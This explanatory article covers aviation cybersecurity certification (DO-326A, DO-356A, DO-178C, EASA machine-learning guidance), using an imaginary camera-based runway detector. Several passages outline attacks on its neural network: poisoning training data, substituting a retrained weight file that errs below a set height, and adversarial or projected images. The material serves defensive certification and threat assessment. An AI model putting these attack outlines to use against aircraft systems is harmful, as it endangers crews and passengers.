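# Airworthiness security standards and information security objectives for machine learning in aircraft

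## Certification, attackers and machine learning: the basic concepts

Airworthiness security is the part of aircraft certification that deals with deliberate electronic attacks on an aircraft's systems. Safety assessment, an older discipline, deals with parts that break and mistakes that engineers make. DO-326A and its companion standards cover attacks, while a separate family of safety standards includes DO-178C, which is used to show that software does what it should. Since 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also published guidance on machine learning, because manufacturers want to use functions in aircraft that a computer has learned from examples. An attacker may target such a function in new ways, by corrupting the examples, altering the learned model, or showing the model a picture designed to mislead it.

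### Laws, accepted methods and standards

An aircraft is airworthy when it conforms to an approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. An authority approves the design through type certification. The manufacturer, called the applicant, shows that its aircraft, engine or propeller meets the safety rules, and the authority issues a type certificate. Later changes to the design, such as a new landing aid, also need approval. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

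Regulations set out what the applicant must achieve. The main US rule for equipment on large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires among other things that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", but it does not prescribe how to prove this. Authorities therefore publish methods they will accept, which EASA calls acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and the FAA issues as advisory circulars. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's circular on section 25.1309, states that its contents are not law and that applicants may propose another method. However, an applicant who chooses the FAA's method for software must follow it in all applicable respects, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

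Most of the technical detail is in separate standards, which industry committees write under three bodies: RTCA (originally the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics) in the United States, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), and SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. RTCA and EUROCAE publish equivalent texts under different numbers, so DO-178C is also ED-12C and DO-326A is also ED-202A; the last letter marks the revision. A standard carries weight in certification once an authority recognises it. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) recognises the security standards. An applicant may use another method, but must still meet the underlying requirements and persuade EASA to accept that method.

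Four standards cover safety. ARP4754B governs the development of whole aircraft and their systems. ARP4761 provides the methods for assessing safety, such as fault trees. DO-178C governs software, and DO-254 governs electronic hardware. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) sets out this division in its scope, where it also refers readers to DO-326A for security.

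### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Safety assessment starts from what happens to the aircraft when a function fails. The FAA defines a failure condition as a condition, caused or contributed to by failures or errors, that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people. One function can have several failure conditions. For example, a runway display can go blank, or it can draw the runway in the wrong place. The second is probably worse because nothing alerts the pilot.

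The FAA grades failure conditions by their effect and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each grade. The last column of the table gives the development assurance level (DAL) that usually corresponds to each grade.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
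| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

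A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million flight hours. At the limit for a major failure condition, the fleet would experience it about 900 times, less than once per aircraft. A hazardous condition at its limit would occur about nine times, and a catastrophic one would have about a 9% chance of occurring. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition.

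Probabilities of this kind work well for components that wear out but poorly for design mistakes. A software error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, and a complex system has too many states to test them all. Engineers therefore rely on development assurance, which EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines as planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The DAL sets how much of that work a function or item needs. The engineering website RF Essentials, which gives the full mapping from severity to level, notes that the aircraft-level safety assessment assigns the level, not the supplier.

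### Attackers and random faults

The FAA's analysis includes "external events" such as lightning, icing and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (DO-356A), which RTCA published in 2018 as the methods companion to DO-326A, says that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption".

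RTCA defines intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) as a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because of human action, in which someone without authorisation gains access to information or aircraft system interfaces, or uses, discloses, denies, disrupts, modifies or destroys them. This includes malware, forged data and the effects of external systems on the aircraft, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance. Installing a doctored file from a mechanic's laptop is therefore IUEI, while cutting a cable is a matter for physical security. In a footnote to its 2024 proposal for security rules, a copy of which AVweb (2024) published, the FAA gives electromagnetic jamming as an example of what IUEI excludes.

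Redundancy is the standard remedy for faults, but it may not stop an attacker. Suppose two computers fail independently, each about once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten times better than the catastrophic limit. Now suppose both run the same software and an attacker has found a flaw in it. The same attack works on both computers, so their failures are no longer independent and the probabilities can't be multiplied this way. The attacker can also wait for the worst moment, such as the last seconds before touchdown, and can try again with a better method after failing.

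An attack therefore has no stable rate to put into a fault tree. EASA instead rates security risk by combining the severity of the outcome with the difficulty of the attack. The outcome is called a threat condition, the security counterpart of a failure condition. The path to it, from an attacker through an interface and a vulnerability, is called a threat scenario. DO-326A turns these ideas into a sequence of certification activities. But difficulty is less settled than a failure rate, especially for machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the range of effective attacks as wide and rapidly evolving.

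### The runway detector

The following imaginary system illustrates these ideas. A camera in the nose of an aircraft films the view ahead. A neural network finds the runway in each image, and a cockpit display shows the pilot where the runway is and how far the aircraft has strayed from the approach path. The system only advises the pilot, who makes the decisions and flies the aircraft. The detector is not connected to the autopilot.

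This illustrative design resembles a real one. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), EASA analyses a visual landing system by the company Daedalean, which works in daylight and clear weather with a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor. Ordinary software prepares each image, a neural network analyses it, and more ordinary software tracks and filters the result. EASA calls a model together with its pre-processing and post-processing an AI/ML constituent. The constituent has an operational design domain (ODD), the declared range of conditions in which it should work. A runway detector's ODD would include altitude, distance to the runway, weather, brightness and contrast. Research has moved further towards automation. *LARD 2.0* (2026) surveys systems that run from runway detection to guidance, and the developers of some of these systems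 validated them in realistic flight or simulator campaigns.

The imaginary detector is assumed to be DAL C, which means that its worst failure condition is major. This is generous, because EASA considers that Daedalean's system could contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, which normally leads to DAL B. For now, the agency accepts no AI/ML constituent that contains items at level A or B, and it doesn't allow the level of an item inside the constituent to be lowered. A real applicant would therefore have to show that a false runway position reduces safety margins without overwhelming the crew, for example because the pilot can see the runway and has other guidance to compare.

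An attacker could reach the detector in four places:

- The camera accepts whatever light enters the lens, so anyone who can change the scene can change the input.
- The data loader is the equipment with which mechanics install software and databases, including the network itself.
- The maintenance port lets mechanics run tests and read out fault records and memory.
- The training data supplier photographs runways and labels the pictures. It never touches the aircraft, yet its files determine what the network learns.

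### From training data to the aircraft

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Write it as f(x; w), where x is an image and w stands for all the weights. For the detector, the output is the position of the four corners of the runway. The training data are pairs of an image xᵢ and a label yᵢ, the corner positions that a person has marked in that image. Training searches for weights that make the average error small, for example

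L(w) = (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ‖²

where N is the number of images. The learning algorithm starts from more or less random weights, computes in which direction a small change of w would lower L, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then check the result on test images that played no part in training.

Training produces the trained model. Engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, often by storing each weight with fewer digits, and the result is called the inference model. Mechanics install it through the data loader. In flight, the detector only computes outputs from inputs, and its weights stay fixed.

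A neural network learns to recognize runways from examples, without anyone writing down what a runway looks like. This complicates certification, because DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that assurance of a neural network often consists only of measuring its performance on data held back from training. In *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), SAE International was already reviewing whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning. EASA's answer is learning assurance, a process for gaining confidence in a trained model through its data, training and verification.

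Attacks can be grouped by where they occur in the same life cycle. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data before or during training, perhaps at the supplier, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Model tampering changes the model itself after training, whether in storage, in transit, in the data loader or in the aircraft's memory. An evasion attack changes only the model's input in operation, so that the detector reports a runway in the wrong place or none at all. In an oracle attack, the attacker feeds the model chosen inputs, for example on a spare unit on a workbench, and studies the outputs, often to prepare one of the other attacks.

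Attack names vary between sources. EASA's glossary classes altering a model as a form of poisoning, whereas Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning and model poisoning separately.

EASA calls a model stable if small changes in input cause only small changes in output: whenever ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, for suitable small δ and ε. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for an altered image x′, called an adversarial input, that is close to the original x but violates the second inequality. EASA gives a less subtle example, in which someone projects images onto a runway so that a visual landing aid warns the pilot of an object there.

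RTCA's definition of IUEI does not clearly include or exclude that example. The projector touches no aircraft system and sends no electronic message, which suggests a physical attack, but the network in effect receives forged data, which the definition includes. EASA still asks applicants to consider evasion in the security risk assessment, so a manufacturer of the runway detector could not leave the projector out of its assessment.

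## How aviation came to assess cyberattacks, 2005 to 2018

### The sabotage exclusion

The exclusion of sabotage from safety assessment is older than the FAA's 2024 guidance. When engineers assess a failure condition, they combine failures and errors with events outside the aircraft, such as an engine stopping in icing conditions. The definition of an event determines which combinations they study. In June 2002, a committee that advises the FAA on rulemaking completed a draft revision of 25.1309. The draft, included in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update*, lists weather, runway conditions, bird strikes and cabin fires as events and states that the term "does not cover sabotage". EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which also contains the European guidance on 25.1309, has almost the same wording.

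An applicant could therefore assess a flight computer correctly and completely without asking whether someone might deliberately replace its software. Designers relied on separation instead. Blecken, Hintze and God, in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, describe a tradition of keeping systems physically and logically apart, especially safety-critical ones. They argue that this is no longer feasible when airlines want connected services. One of their examples is a business-class seat whose motors send data off the aircraft so that the airline can replace them before they fail. An attacker could try to get into the aircraft's systems through any such connection.

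### The Boeing 787 special conditions

Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 in March 2003. The aircraft's networks formed three domains: aircraft control, which included flight controls and navigation; airline information, for the airline's business and administration; and passenger information and entertainment. Earlier aircraft had isolated the control and airline domains. On the 787, both might be open to wireless systems, satellite links and the internet. Airlines would also be able to send software and databases to the aircraft electronically and load them into its control systems.

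The FAA (2007) concluded that neither its regulations nor its safety assessment methods addressed the vulnerabilities that this could create. In December 2007 it responded with two sets of special conditions, which are extra requirements for a single design with a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover. Under the conditions on external access, Boeing had to protect the control and airline domains from unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, assess the threats, including any that maintenance might introduce, and mitigate them. Under the stricter conditions on passenger access, published as the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008), the design "shall prevent all inadvertent or malicious changes" to those two domains.

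Airbus commented on both drafts and raised most of the problems that the later standards had to solve. It read "shall prevent all" as allowing no exceptions. Airbus argued that because threats evolve very rapidly, a manufacturer could not demonstrate such protection for an aircraft's whole life unless it cut the passenger network off completely, without even a shared satellite link. It wanted the FAA to accept residual vulnerabilities that a security risk analysis had found tolerable. The FAA agreed that its wording allowed no adverse changes, but kept it. The agency believed that technology already existed to let domains share resources without letting unauthorised users in.

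On external access, Airbus asked, "when is an identified risk considered mitigated?" The draft required Boeing to minimise the likelihood of three conditions that resembled the FAA's description of a major failure condition, so an applicant might conclude that an attack was acceptable if its probability was below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Airbus warned that this figure could be irrelevant because an attack might have worse consequences, and it proposed resolving the question with a security threat analysis. The FAA agreed that applicants should carry out such an analysis, and it removed the reference to likelihood from its final text. But it set no general threshold. It had developed criteria only for the 787 and expected to judge some residual vulnerabilities case by case.

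Airbus also asked whether misuse by an authorised person counted as unauthorised access, and how far an applicant could trust the maintenance organisation. Both questions matter for the runway detector, because mechanics load its neural network. The FAA made the applicant responsible for answering them. Its examples of protection included defining who is authorised, authenticating users, storing software loads on secured servers and making sure each load reaches the right system.

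Special conditions apply only to the design the FAA wrote them for and to closely related models on the same certificate, so the agency had to keep writing new ones. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2010) covered external access to the Boeing 747-8, and the Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026) covered external access for a Honeywell project on the Boeing 757-200.

### From DO-326 to DO-356A

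Meanwhile, two committees were working on a general method. According to the *DO-326B / ED-202B Intro to Aviation Cyber-Security White Paper* from AFuzion, a training company, the industry began this work around 2005, and EUROCAE formed Working Group 72 (WG-72) in 2006. RTCA established its counterpart, Special Committee 216 (SC-216), on 26 June 2007, about two months after the FAA published its drafts for the 787. In its replies to Airbus, the FAA named both groups and said it hoped to endorse their results.

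The committees wrote separate documents instead of adding security to ARP4754 and DO-178, which were both under revision at the time. AFuzion gives several reasons for this choice. Security needs its own expertise and also concerns hardware. The older standards drew their authority from the guidance on 25.1309, which excluded sabotage, and changing that guidance might have taken a decade.

| Document | Published | What it added |
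|---|---|---|
| DO-326 / ED-202 | December 2010 | Security activities, data and objectives for certification |
| DO-326A / ED-202A | August / June 2014 | A narrower core text on what applicants must do |
| DO-355 / ED-204 | 2014 | Guidance for aircraft in service |
| DO-356 / ED-203 | 2014 / 2015 | Methods for carrying out the process, in two differing versions |
| DO-356A / ED-203A | 2018 | A single set of methods |

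The 2010 European text covered harm from human action, whether "intentional or unintentional". Its 2014 revision, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), or ED-202A, covers only intentional interaction and leaves mistakes to the safety standards. The American counterpart, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), or DO-326A, is limited to transport aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats and states that it is not intended for smaller aeroplanes, helicopters or engines. EUROCAE allows applicants to tailor ED-202A to these products. A company that wanted to put the runway detector in a small aeroplane would therefore have found support only in the European text.

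The applicant writes down its assumptions about systems on the ground, whose security neither version directly covers. For the runway detector, it might assume that the airline controls who can log in to the server from which mechanics download the network's weights. DO-355 addresses the airline's side of that assumption. AFuzion lists eleven subjects in DO-355, including the handling of airborne software, ground support equipment, digital certificates, security incidents and staff training.

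The methods took longer to agree on. DO-356 came out in September 2014 and ED-203 in 2015, and AFuzion reports that they took different approaches. After an FAA advisory committee reported on aircraft security in 2016, SC-216 was told to harmonise its guidance with WG-72. The result was DO-356A/ED-203A, a 370-page document that contains worked examples and the security assurance levels, which set how rigorously developers must build and check a security measure.

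AFuzion's page also wrongly implies that DO-326B and ED-202B were in force by 2019. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) dates ED-202B to October 2024, and Goebel's *New Publication* (2024) gives the day as 17 October. RTCA now sells DO-326B as well. The revision improves the discussion of the security process, expands the section on change impact analysis, and adds a questionnaire for assessing a change. When the draft went out for consultation, EUROCAE (2024) explained that this was necessary because some aircraft had been certified without any security assessment, and applicants needed to know the minimum work required when a later modification exposes such an aircraft to attack. Adding a runway detector to an old airliner could be such a modification.

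The new revision has not replaced the old one in Europe's accepted methods. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) lists DO-326A, DO-356A and DO-355A as the versions that EASA's AMC 20-42 recognises. DO-356A may also change. EUROCAE's work programme entry *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* lists a draft amendment to ED-203A, the EUROCAE equivalent of DO-356A, with a target date of September 2025.

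### The DO-326A process

The DO-326A process runs alongside the aircraft's development and safety assessment and takes information from both. AFuzion counts 14 activities with 62 objectives. Many activities come in pairs, one for the whole aircraft and one for each system. The table groups the activities in rough order of work, although engineers go back and forth between them.

| Step | Main input | Main output |
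|---|---|---|
| Plan for security aspects of certification | Description of the aircraft or change; applicable requirements | A plan, agreed with the authority, of activities and evidence |
| Security scope definition | Functions, architecture and interfaces | Assets to protect, security perimeter, assumptions about the outside |
| Preliminary risk assessment | The scope; failure conditions from the safety assessment | Threat conditions, threat scenarios, first risk ratings |
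| Security architecture and measures | Risks that are too high | Security requirements, a protected design, guidance for integrators and operators |
| Security verification | The measures as built | Test and analysis results, including any vulnerabilities |
| Final risk assessment | The finished design and the verification results | The remaining risk and a decision on whether it is acceptable |
| Summary of the plan | All the evidence | A statement to the authority of what the applicant did and any departures from the plan |

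**Planning.** The applicant and the authority agree at the start on what the applicant will deliver, which depends on how severe the worst effect could be. *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards* (Torens) lists eight plans in its summary of DO-326A. If the worst effect is minor, all eight are negotiable with the authority. If it is major, as for the runway detector, the standard recommends five and leaves three to negotiation. The split is the same for hazardous and catastrophic effects, but two of the plans also require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking.

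**Scope.** The security perimeter separates what the applicant protects from what the applicant only makes assumptions about. For the detector, the perimeter would enclose the camera, the computer that runs the neural network, and the link to the display. Its entry points are the lens, the data loader and the maintenance port. The supplier of training data is outside the perimeter, so the applicant would probably only assume that the supplier's pictures and labels are genuine.

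In the preliminary assessment, engineers ask at aircraft level which attacks would matter to safety. For the detector, the main threat condition is a false runway position that looks correct to the pilot. At system level, they ask how an attacker could cause this through each entry point. DO-326A allows more than one technique for this. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (2022) uses STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Replacing the network's weights, for example, would be tampering. The paper then matches each attack to the people who might carry it out and the capabilities they would need.

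**Architecture and measures.** If the preliminary rating is too high, the applicant changes the design, for example by removing a connection, locking the maintenance port in flight, or making the computer reject files from unknown sources. Some protection depends on the company that integrates the system and on the airline, so the applicant also writes guidance for them.

**Verification and final assessment.** Engineers then check that the measures work, partly by trying to defeat them, which is called refutation. Torens places the preliminary assessments on the left side of the V-model diagram, where design runs down, and the final assessments opposite them on the right, where checking runs up. Suppose a test shows that the detector's maintenance port accepts files that the data loader would reject. The preliminary rating assumed this was impossible, so the final rating must be higher, and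 the applicant must either fix the port or justify the risk.

**Summary.** The closing document compares the completed work with the plan and is the applicant's case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How to rate a threat scenario

DO-326A leaves the rating method to DO-356A. Severity has the same grades as failure conditions, and the level of threat measures how easily an attacker could complete the scenario. An acceptability matrix shows which combinations of the two are tolerable.

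The applicant can take credit for a security measure by lowering the level of threat, but only if the measure lies on the attacker's path and there is evidence that it works. A strong password on the maintenance port, for example, gets no credit against an attack through the data loader. A measure that only makes the attack harder does not change the severity, because a false runway position is just as dangerous however difficult the attack was.

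The car industry uses a similar method to grade the difficulty of an attack. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) considers the attacker's expertise, time, equipment, knowledge of the target, and opportunity. In one example, the attack requires an expert and 14 days of work but only standard equipment and public information, and the attacker has unlimited opportunity. The paper rates its feasibility as high. Combined with a major effect on safety, this gives a risk of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another scenario, with medium feasibility and a moderate effect, gets a 2.

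The following illustrative matrix has the same general form as an aviation matrix, but an applicant would use values agreed with the authority.

| Level of threat | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| High | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
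| Low | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Extremely low | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The matrix resembles the safety table, in which worse effects must be rarer, but a level of threat is not a failure probability. EASA defines the average probability per flight hour as

p = N / T

where N is the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of the type and T is their total flight hours. Engineers can estimate N from the failure rates of components. For an attack, N depends on whether anyone tries. It could be zero for twenty years and then jump when someone publishes a working method, because the same altered file might fit every aircraft of the type.

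The grades also only rank. "High" is worse than "moderate" by an unknown factor, so engineers can't multiply two grades as they multiply the probabilities of independent failures. A grade can also go out of date even if the aircraft doesn't change. AFuzion notes that the environment can become more hostile simply over time, and concludes that manufacturers need to repeat the risk analysis periodically.

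### A substituted weight file

Suppose an attacker wants the runway detector to draw the runway too far to the left. The attacker gets hold of a laptop that an airline's mechanics use to load software, copies the file with the network's weights, and retrains the network so that the error appears only below a certain height. The attacker then puts the altered file back on the laptop. At the next update, an authorised mechanic follows the procedure and installs the file through the data loader.

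In the original design, the aircraft checks each file against a 32-bit checksum, a number computed from the file's contents. This reliably detects accidental corruption, since a randomly corrupted file has only about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching the checksum. But it doesn't stop this attacker, who computes a new checksum for the altered file and stores it alongside.

The applicant therefore adds a digital signature. The developer computes a fingerprint H(F) of the genuine file F and signs it with a secret key k:

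s = Signₖ(H(F))

The aircraft holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. When a file F′ arrives, the aircraft computes its fingerprint H(F′) and accepts the file only if the signature s is valid for that fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and an attacker without k can't sign the new fingerprint.

All the ratings in the next table are illustrative, and the five factors are those of the car industry's method.

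| | Checksum only | With signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Machine learning and avionics file formats | The same, plus breaking into the developer's signing system |
| Time | Weeks | Months |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer and the secret key |
| Knowledge | The file format, which the copied file reveals | Internal signing procedures |
| Opportunity | Whenever the laptop is unattended | Rare |
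| **Level of threat** | **High** | **Low** |
| **Severity** | **Major** | **Major** |
| **Result** | **Unacceptable** | **Acceptable** |

The credit depends on conditions that the applicant has to verify. The aircraft itself must check the signature, because an attacker who controls the laptop could switch off a check that runs there. The developer must keep the key safe. The aircraft must also reject old versions, or the attacker could install a correctly signed file with a known weakness. Each of these possibilities becomes a threat scenario with its own rating. Corrupted training data also needs its own scenario, because the developer would unknowingly sign the resulting network and the aircraft would accept it.

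### Are the ratings subjective?

The result of such a method depends on who does the rating. In the example, another analyst might decide that few criminals can retrain a neural network and rate the original design as moderate. That rating is acceptable for a major effect, so the aircraft would fly without a signature check. Once the check is in place, a difference of one grade matters less, because both low and moderate are acceptable for a major effect. But if the authority judged a false runway position to be hazardous, a difference of one grade would again decide whether the design was acceptable.

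Airbus had raised a version of this problem in 2007, noting that applicants have no control over a threat and may dispute its likelihood with the authority. It thought a recognised process could remove such disputes. The FAA replied that the applicant's responsibility resembled the one it already had under 25.1309, and that suitable assurance depends on the architecture, its access points and the available protection. Safety assessment also relies on judgement. Under the FAA's guidance on 25.1309, numerical values supplement engineering and operational judgement but do not replace it. A threat rating at least breaks the judgement into parts, so a reviewer can challenge "weeks" or "whenever the laptop is unattended" in the table above without rejecting the whole assessment.

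This is a reasonable defence of using judgement, but it does not show that two competent teams would reach the same rating. The history of the standards suggests they might not. RTCA and EUROCAE started from a shared process but published different methods in 2014 and 2015. Eight years after agreeing on DO-356A, they issued a further document (ER-042 in Europe, RR-003 in the United States) to answer the industry's questions about applying it. According to Papageorgiou, one aim of the later document is consistent interpretation.

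## How the security process connects to DO-178C software assurance

The signature check on the runway detector's weight file counts as lowering the level of threat only if there is evidence that the check works. The check is software, so much of that evidence comes from following DO-178C. But DO-178C addresses unintentional errors, and software free of the errors its developers looked for may still have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

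### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that developers must produce. It does not prescribe an order of work: *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) fits it to Scrum, in which a team develops software in short cycles. The number of objectives depends on the software level, which uses the same letters as the DAL. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which recognises DO-178C in Europe, expects applicants to satisfy every objective for their level. Torens gives these totals:

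| Software level | Objectives | Of these, with independent checking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Rigour increases most from level D to level C. At level D, developers test the finished program against its high-level requirements, but DO-178C has no objectives for the detailed design requirements or the source code. From level C upwards, developers must also meet objectives for both.

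If the loader, the program that receives the detector's weight file, is level C, the team first writes plans and coding standards. It then writes high-level requirements, such as "the loader shall reject any weight file with an invalid signature", and refines them into low-level requirements from which a programmer can write code directly. Trace data link each requirement to its code and tests in both directions, so the team can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

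*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) counts 43 verification objectives among the 71 in DO-178C. Reviewers read the requirements, design and code, and testers derive tests from the requirements. Normal-range tests give the loader a valid file and an invalid one. Robustness tests give it abnormal input, such as an empty file or a header that declares more layers than the file contains.

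The team then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code these tests executed. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, and level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome on its own. For example, if the loader accepts a file only when its signature is valid and its version is not older than the current one, three tests achieve MC/DC: both conditions are true, only the signature is invalid, and only the version is too old. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

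Configuration management applies to all of this work. The team identifies every version, controls changes, records problems and archives what it would need to rebuild the program.

All of this work targets unintended error. According to an FAA report on the reasoning behind DO-178C, the standard's purpose is software that "performs its intended function" with enough confidence in safety. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) lists safety, reliability and predictability as the qualities of concern, with traceability and predictable use of resources as the proxies that evaluators check. Torens finds no guidance on cybersecurity in DO-178C. Engineers write even the robustness tests by imagining what might go wrong, whereas an attacker would study the loader and build a file to get past it.

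### Where the two processes exchange work

The security risk assessment produces security requirements, which enter the DO-178C process as system requirements. For example, if system engineers require the aircraft to reject unsigned weight files, software developers treat this like any other system requirement. *Incorporating DO-326A security airworthiness into software-development life cycle* (Camacho, 2022) describes how developers break such requirements down into lower-level ones that guide the design and code.

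Software development also sends work back to the system processes. Developers sometimes add a derived requirement, which has no parent requirement above it. For example, the loader's designers might decide to keep the previous weight file in memory so that the detector can return to it if a new file fails to load. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's certification engineers, notes that developers must justify such a requirement and pass it to the system processes, including the safety assessment. A safety analyst would probably welcome the spare file, but a security analyst would notice that an attacker could interrupt an update to keep an old, vulnerable file in use. Since DO-178C names only the safety assessment, the applicant should plan to send derived requirements to both analysts.

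Both teams also need the same configuration records and problem reports. The result of a vulnerability test on version 7 of the loader may not hold for version 8. Suppose a tester finds that the loader crashes when a file name exceeds 255 characters. The safety team may leave this report open because no mechanic would use such a name, but an attacker might. *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives* (Butcher, 2021) quotes a warning in DO-356A that developers may know of a defect for years before anyone recognises it as a vulnerability. Butcher adds that a later change to the software can make a harmless bug exploitable.

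Partitioning also serves both processes. It stops programs on the same computer from interfering with each other's memory and processor time, so software of different levels can share hardware. Wind River's *A Security Strategy for Avionics Systems*, a paper from a supplier of partitioned operating systems, uses the same partitions to contain an attacker. Security also requires attention to hidden channels between partitions. A hostile program can vary its running time so that a program in another partition detects the changes and reads them as ones and zeros. Fixed time slots reduce this channel but don't close it completely. A safety analyst, who is concerned with accidents, has little reason to look for a channel that only works when a program uses it deliberately.

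The weight file is field-loadable, meaning that mechanics can install it without removing the equipment. For such software, EASA asks for protection against corruption and partial loading, a way to verify the part number after loading, and a mechanism to prevent the loading function from being enabled inadvertently in cruise or another safety-critical phase. These measures address accidents, but someone who deliberately substitutes the file can copy the part number and load the complete file while the aircraft is parked. The signature requirement therefore has to come from the security assessment.

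DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool, which means building enough confidence in it to rely on its output. It defines five qualification levels, based on the tool's use and potential impact. Butcher reports that DO-356A uses this scheme too. A code analyser that might miss a vulnerability may be qualified at level 5, the least demanding, while scripts that only carry out attacks during a test need no qualification. Qualification can't rule out later tampering with the tool.

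### Security assurance levels

A security assurance level (SAL) expresses how much confidence a security measure must earn. It belongs to a particular measure, such as the signature check, whereas a DAL belongs to a function or an item of software or hardware. Pen Test Partners' *Aviation Cyber Security*, a guide from a security-testing company, warns readers not to confuse the two. The SAL follows from the severity of the threat condition that the measure guards against:

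| Severity of the threat condition | Required SAL | Usual DAL for a failure of the same severity |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | 0 | E |
| Minor | 1 | D |
| Major | 2 | C |
| Hazardous | 3 | B |
| Catastrophic | 3, plus a second measure at 2 | A |

According to Torens, the second measure against a catastrophic attack must be independent of the first, diverse and isolated from it. Two copies of the same signature check would not qualify, because an attacker could use one flaw to bypass both. For the runway detector, where the worst effect is major, the signature check needs SAL 2.

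Torens counts 39 objectives in DO-356A and describes two kinds. Some concern careful development, and a team can meet them by extending its DO-178C process, while others are specific to security. The next table shows roughly how this applies to the loader.

| Evidence for the SAL | Can DO-178C work supply it? |
|---|---|
| The signature check meets its requirements | Yes, through requirements-based tests |
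| The check withstands abnormal input | Largely, through robustness tests |
| The code follows secure coding rules | Partly: DO-178C requires a coding standard, but the team must add the security rules |
| The team controls versions and changes | Largely, through configuration management |
| The team has looked for vulnerabilities, including in purchased components | No |
| Testers have tried to defeat the check | No |
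| Outsiders can't alter the code, tools or signing key during development | No |
| The check remains effective in service | No |

For the development environment, DO-178C requires the team to record which compiler and version it used, so that it can reproduce the program later. It does not require the team to show who could log in to the build server. If an intruder changes the source code before the team sets its baseline, configuration management will preserve the change as part of that baseline.

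### Refutation

Besides trying to show that the loader meets its requirements (verification), testers look for ways to defeat it (refutation). DO-356A lists five refutation methods. Penetration testers attack the system as an intruder would. A fuzzing tool alters valid weight files in thousands of ways and checks for crashes. Static analysis examines the source code for unsafe constructs, and dynamic analysis monitors the program while it runs. Formal proof can show mathematically that a certain error, such as an overflow, never occurs. The three refutation objectives require the applicant to find new vulnerabilities, test how exposed they are, and document the plans and results.

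DO-356A recommends keeping verification and refutation separate because refutation needs an attacker's perspective. Butcher explains that testers who know a design tend to rule out the scenarios that would expose a weakness. Automatically generated tests reduce this bias.

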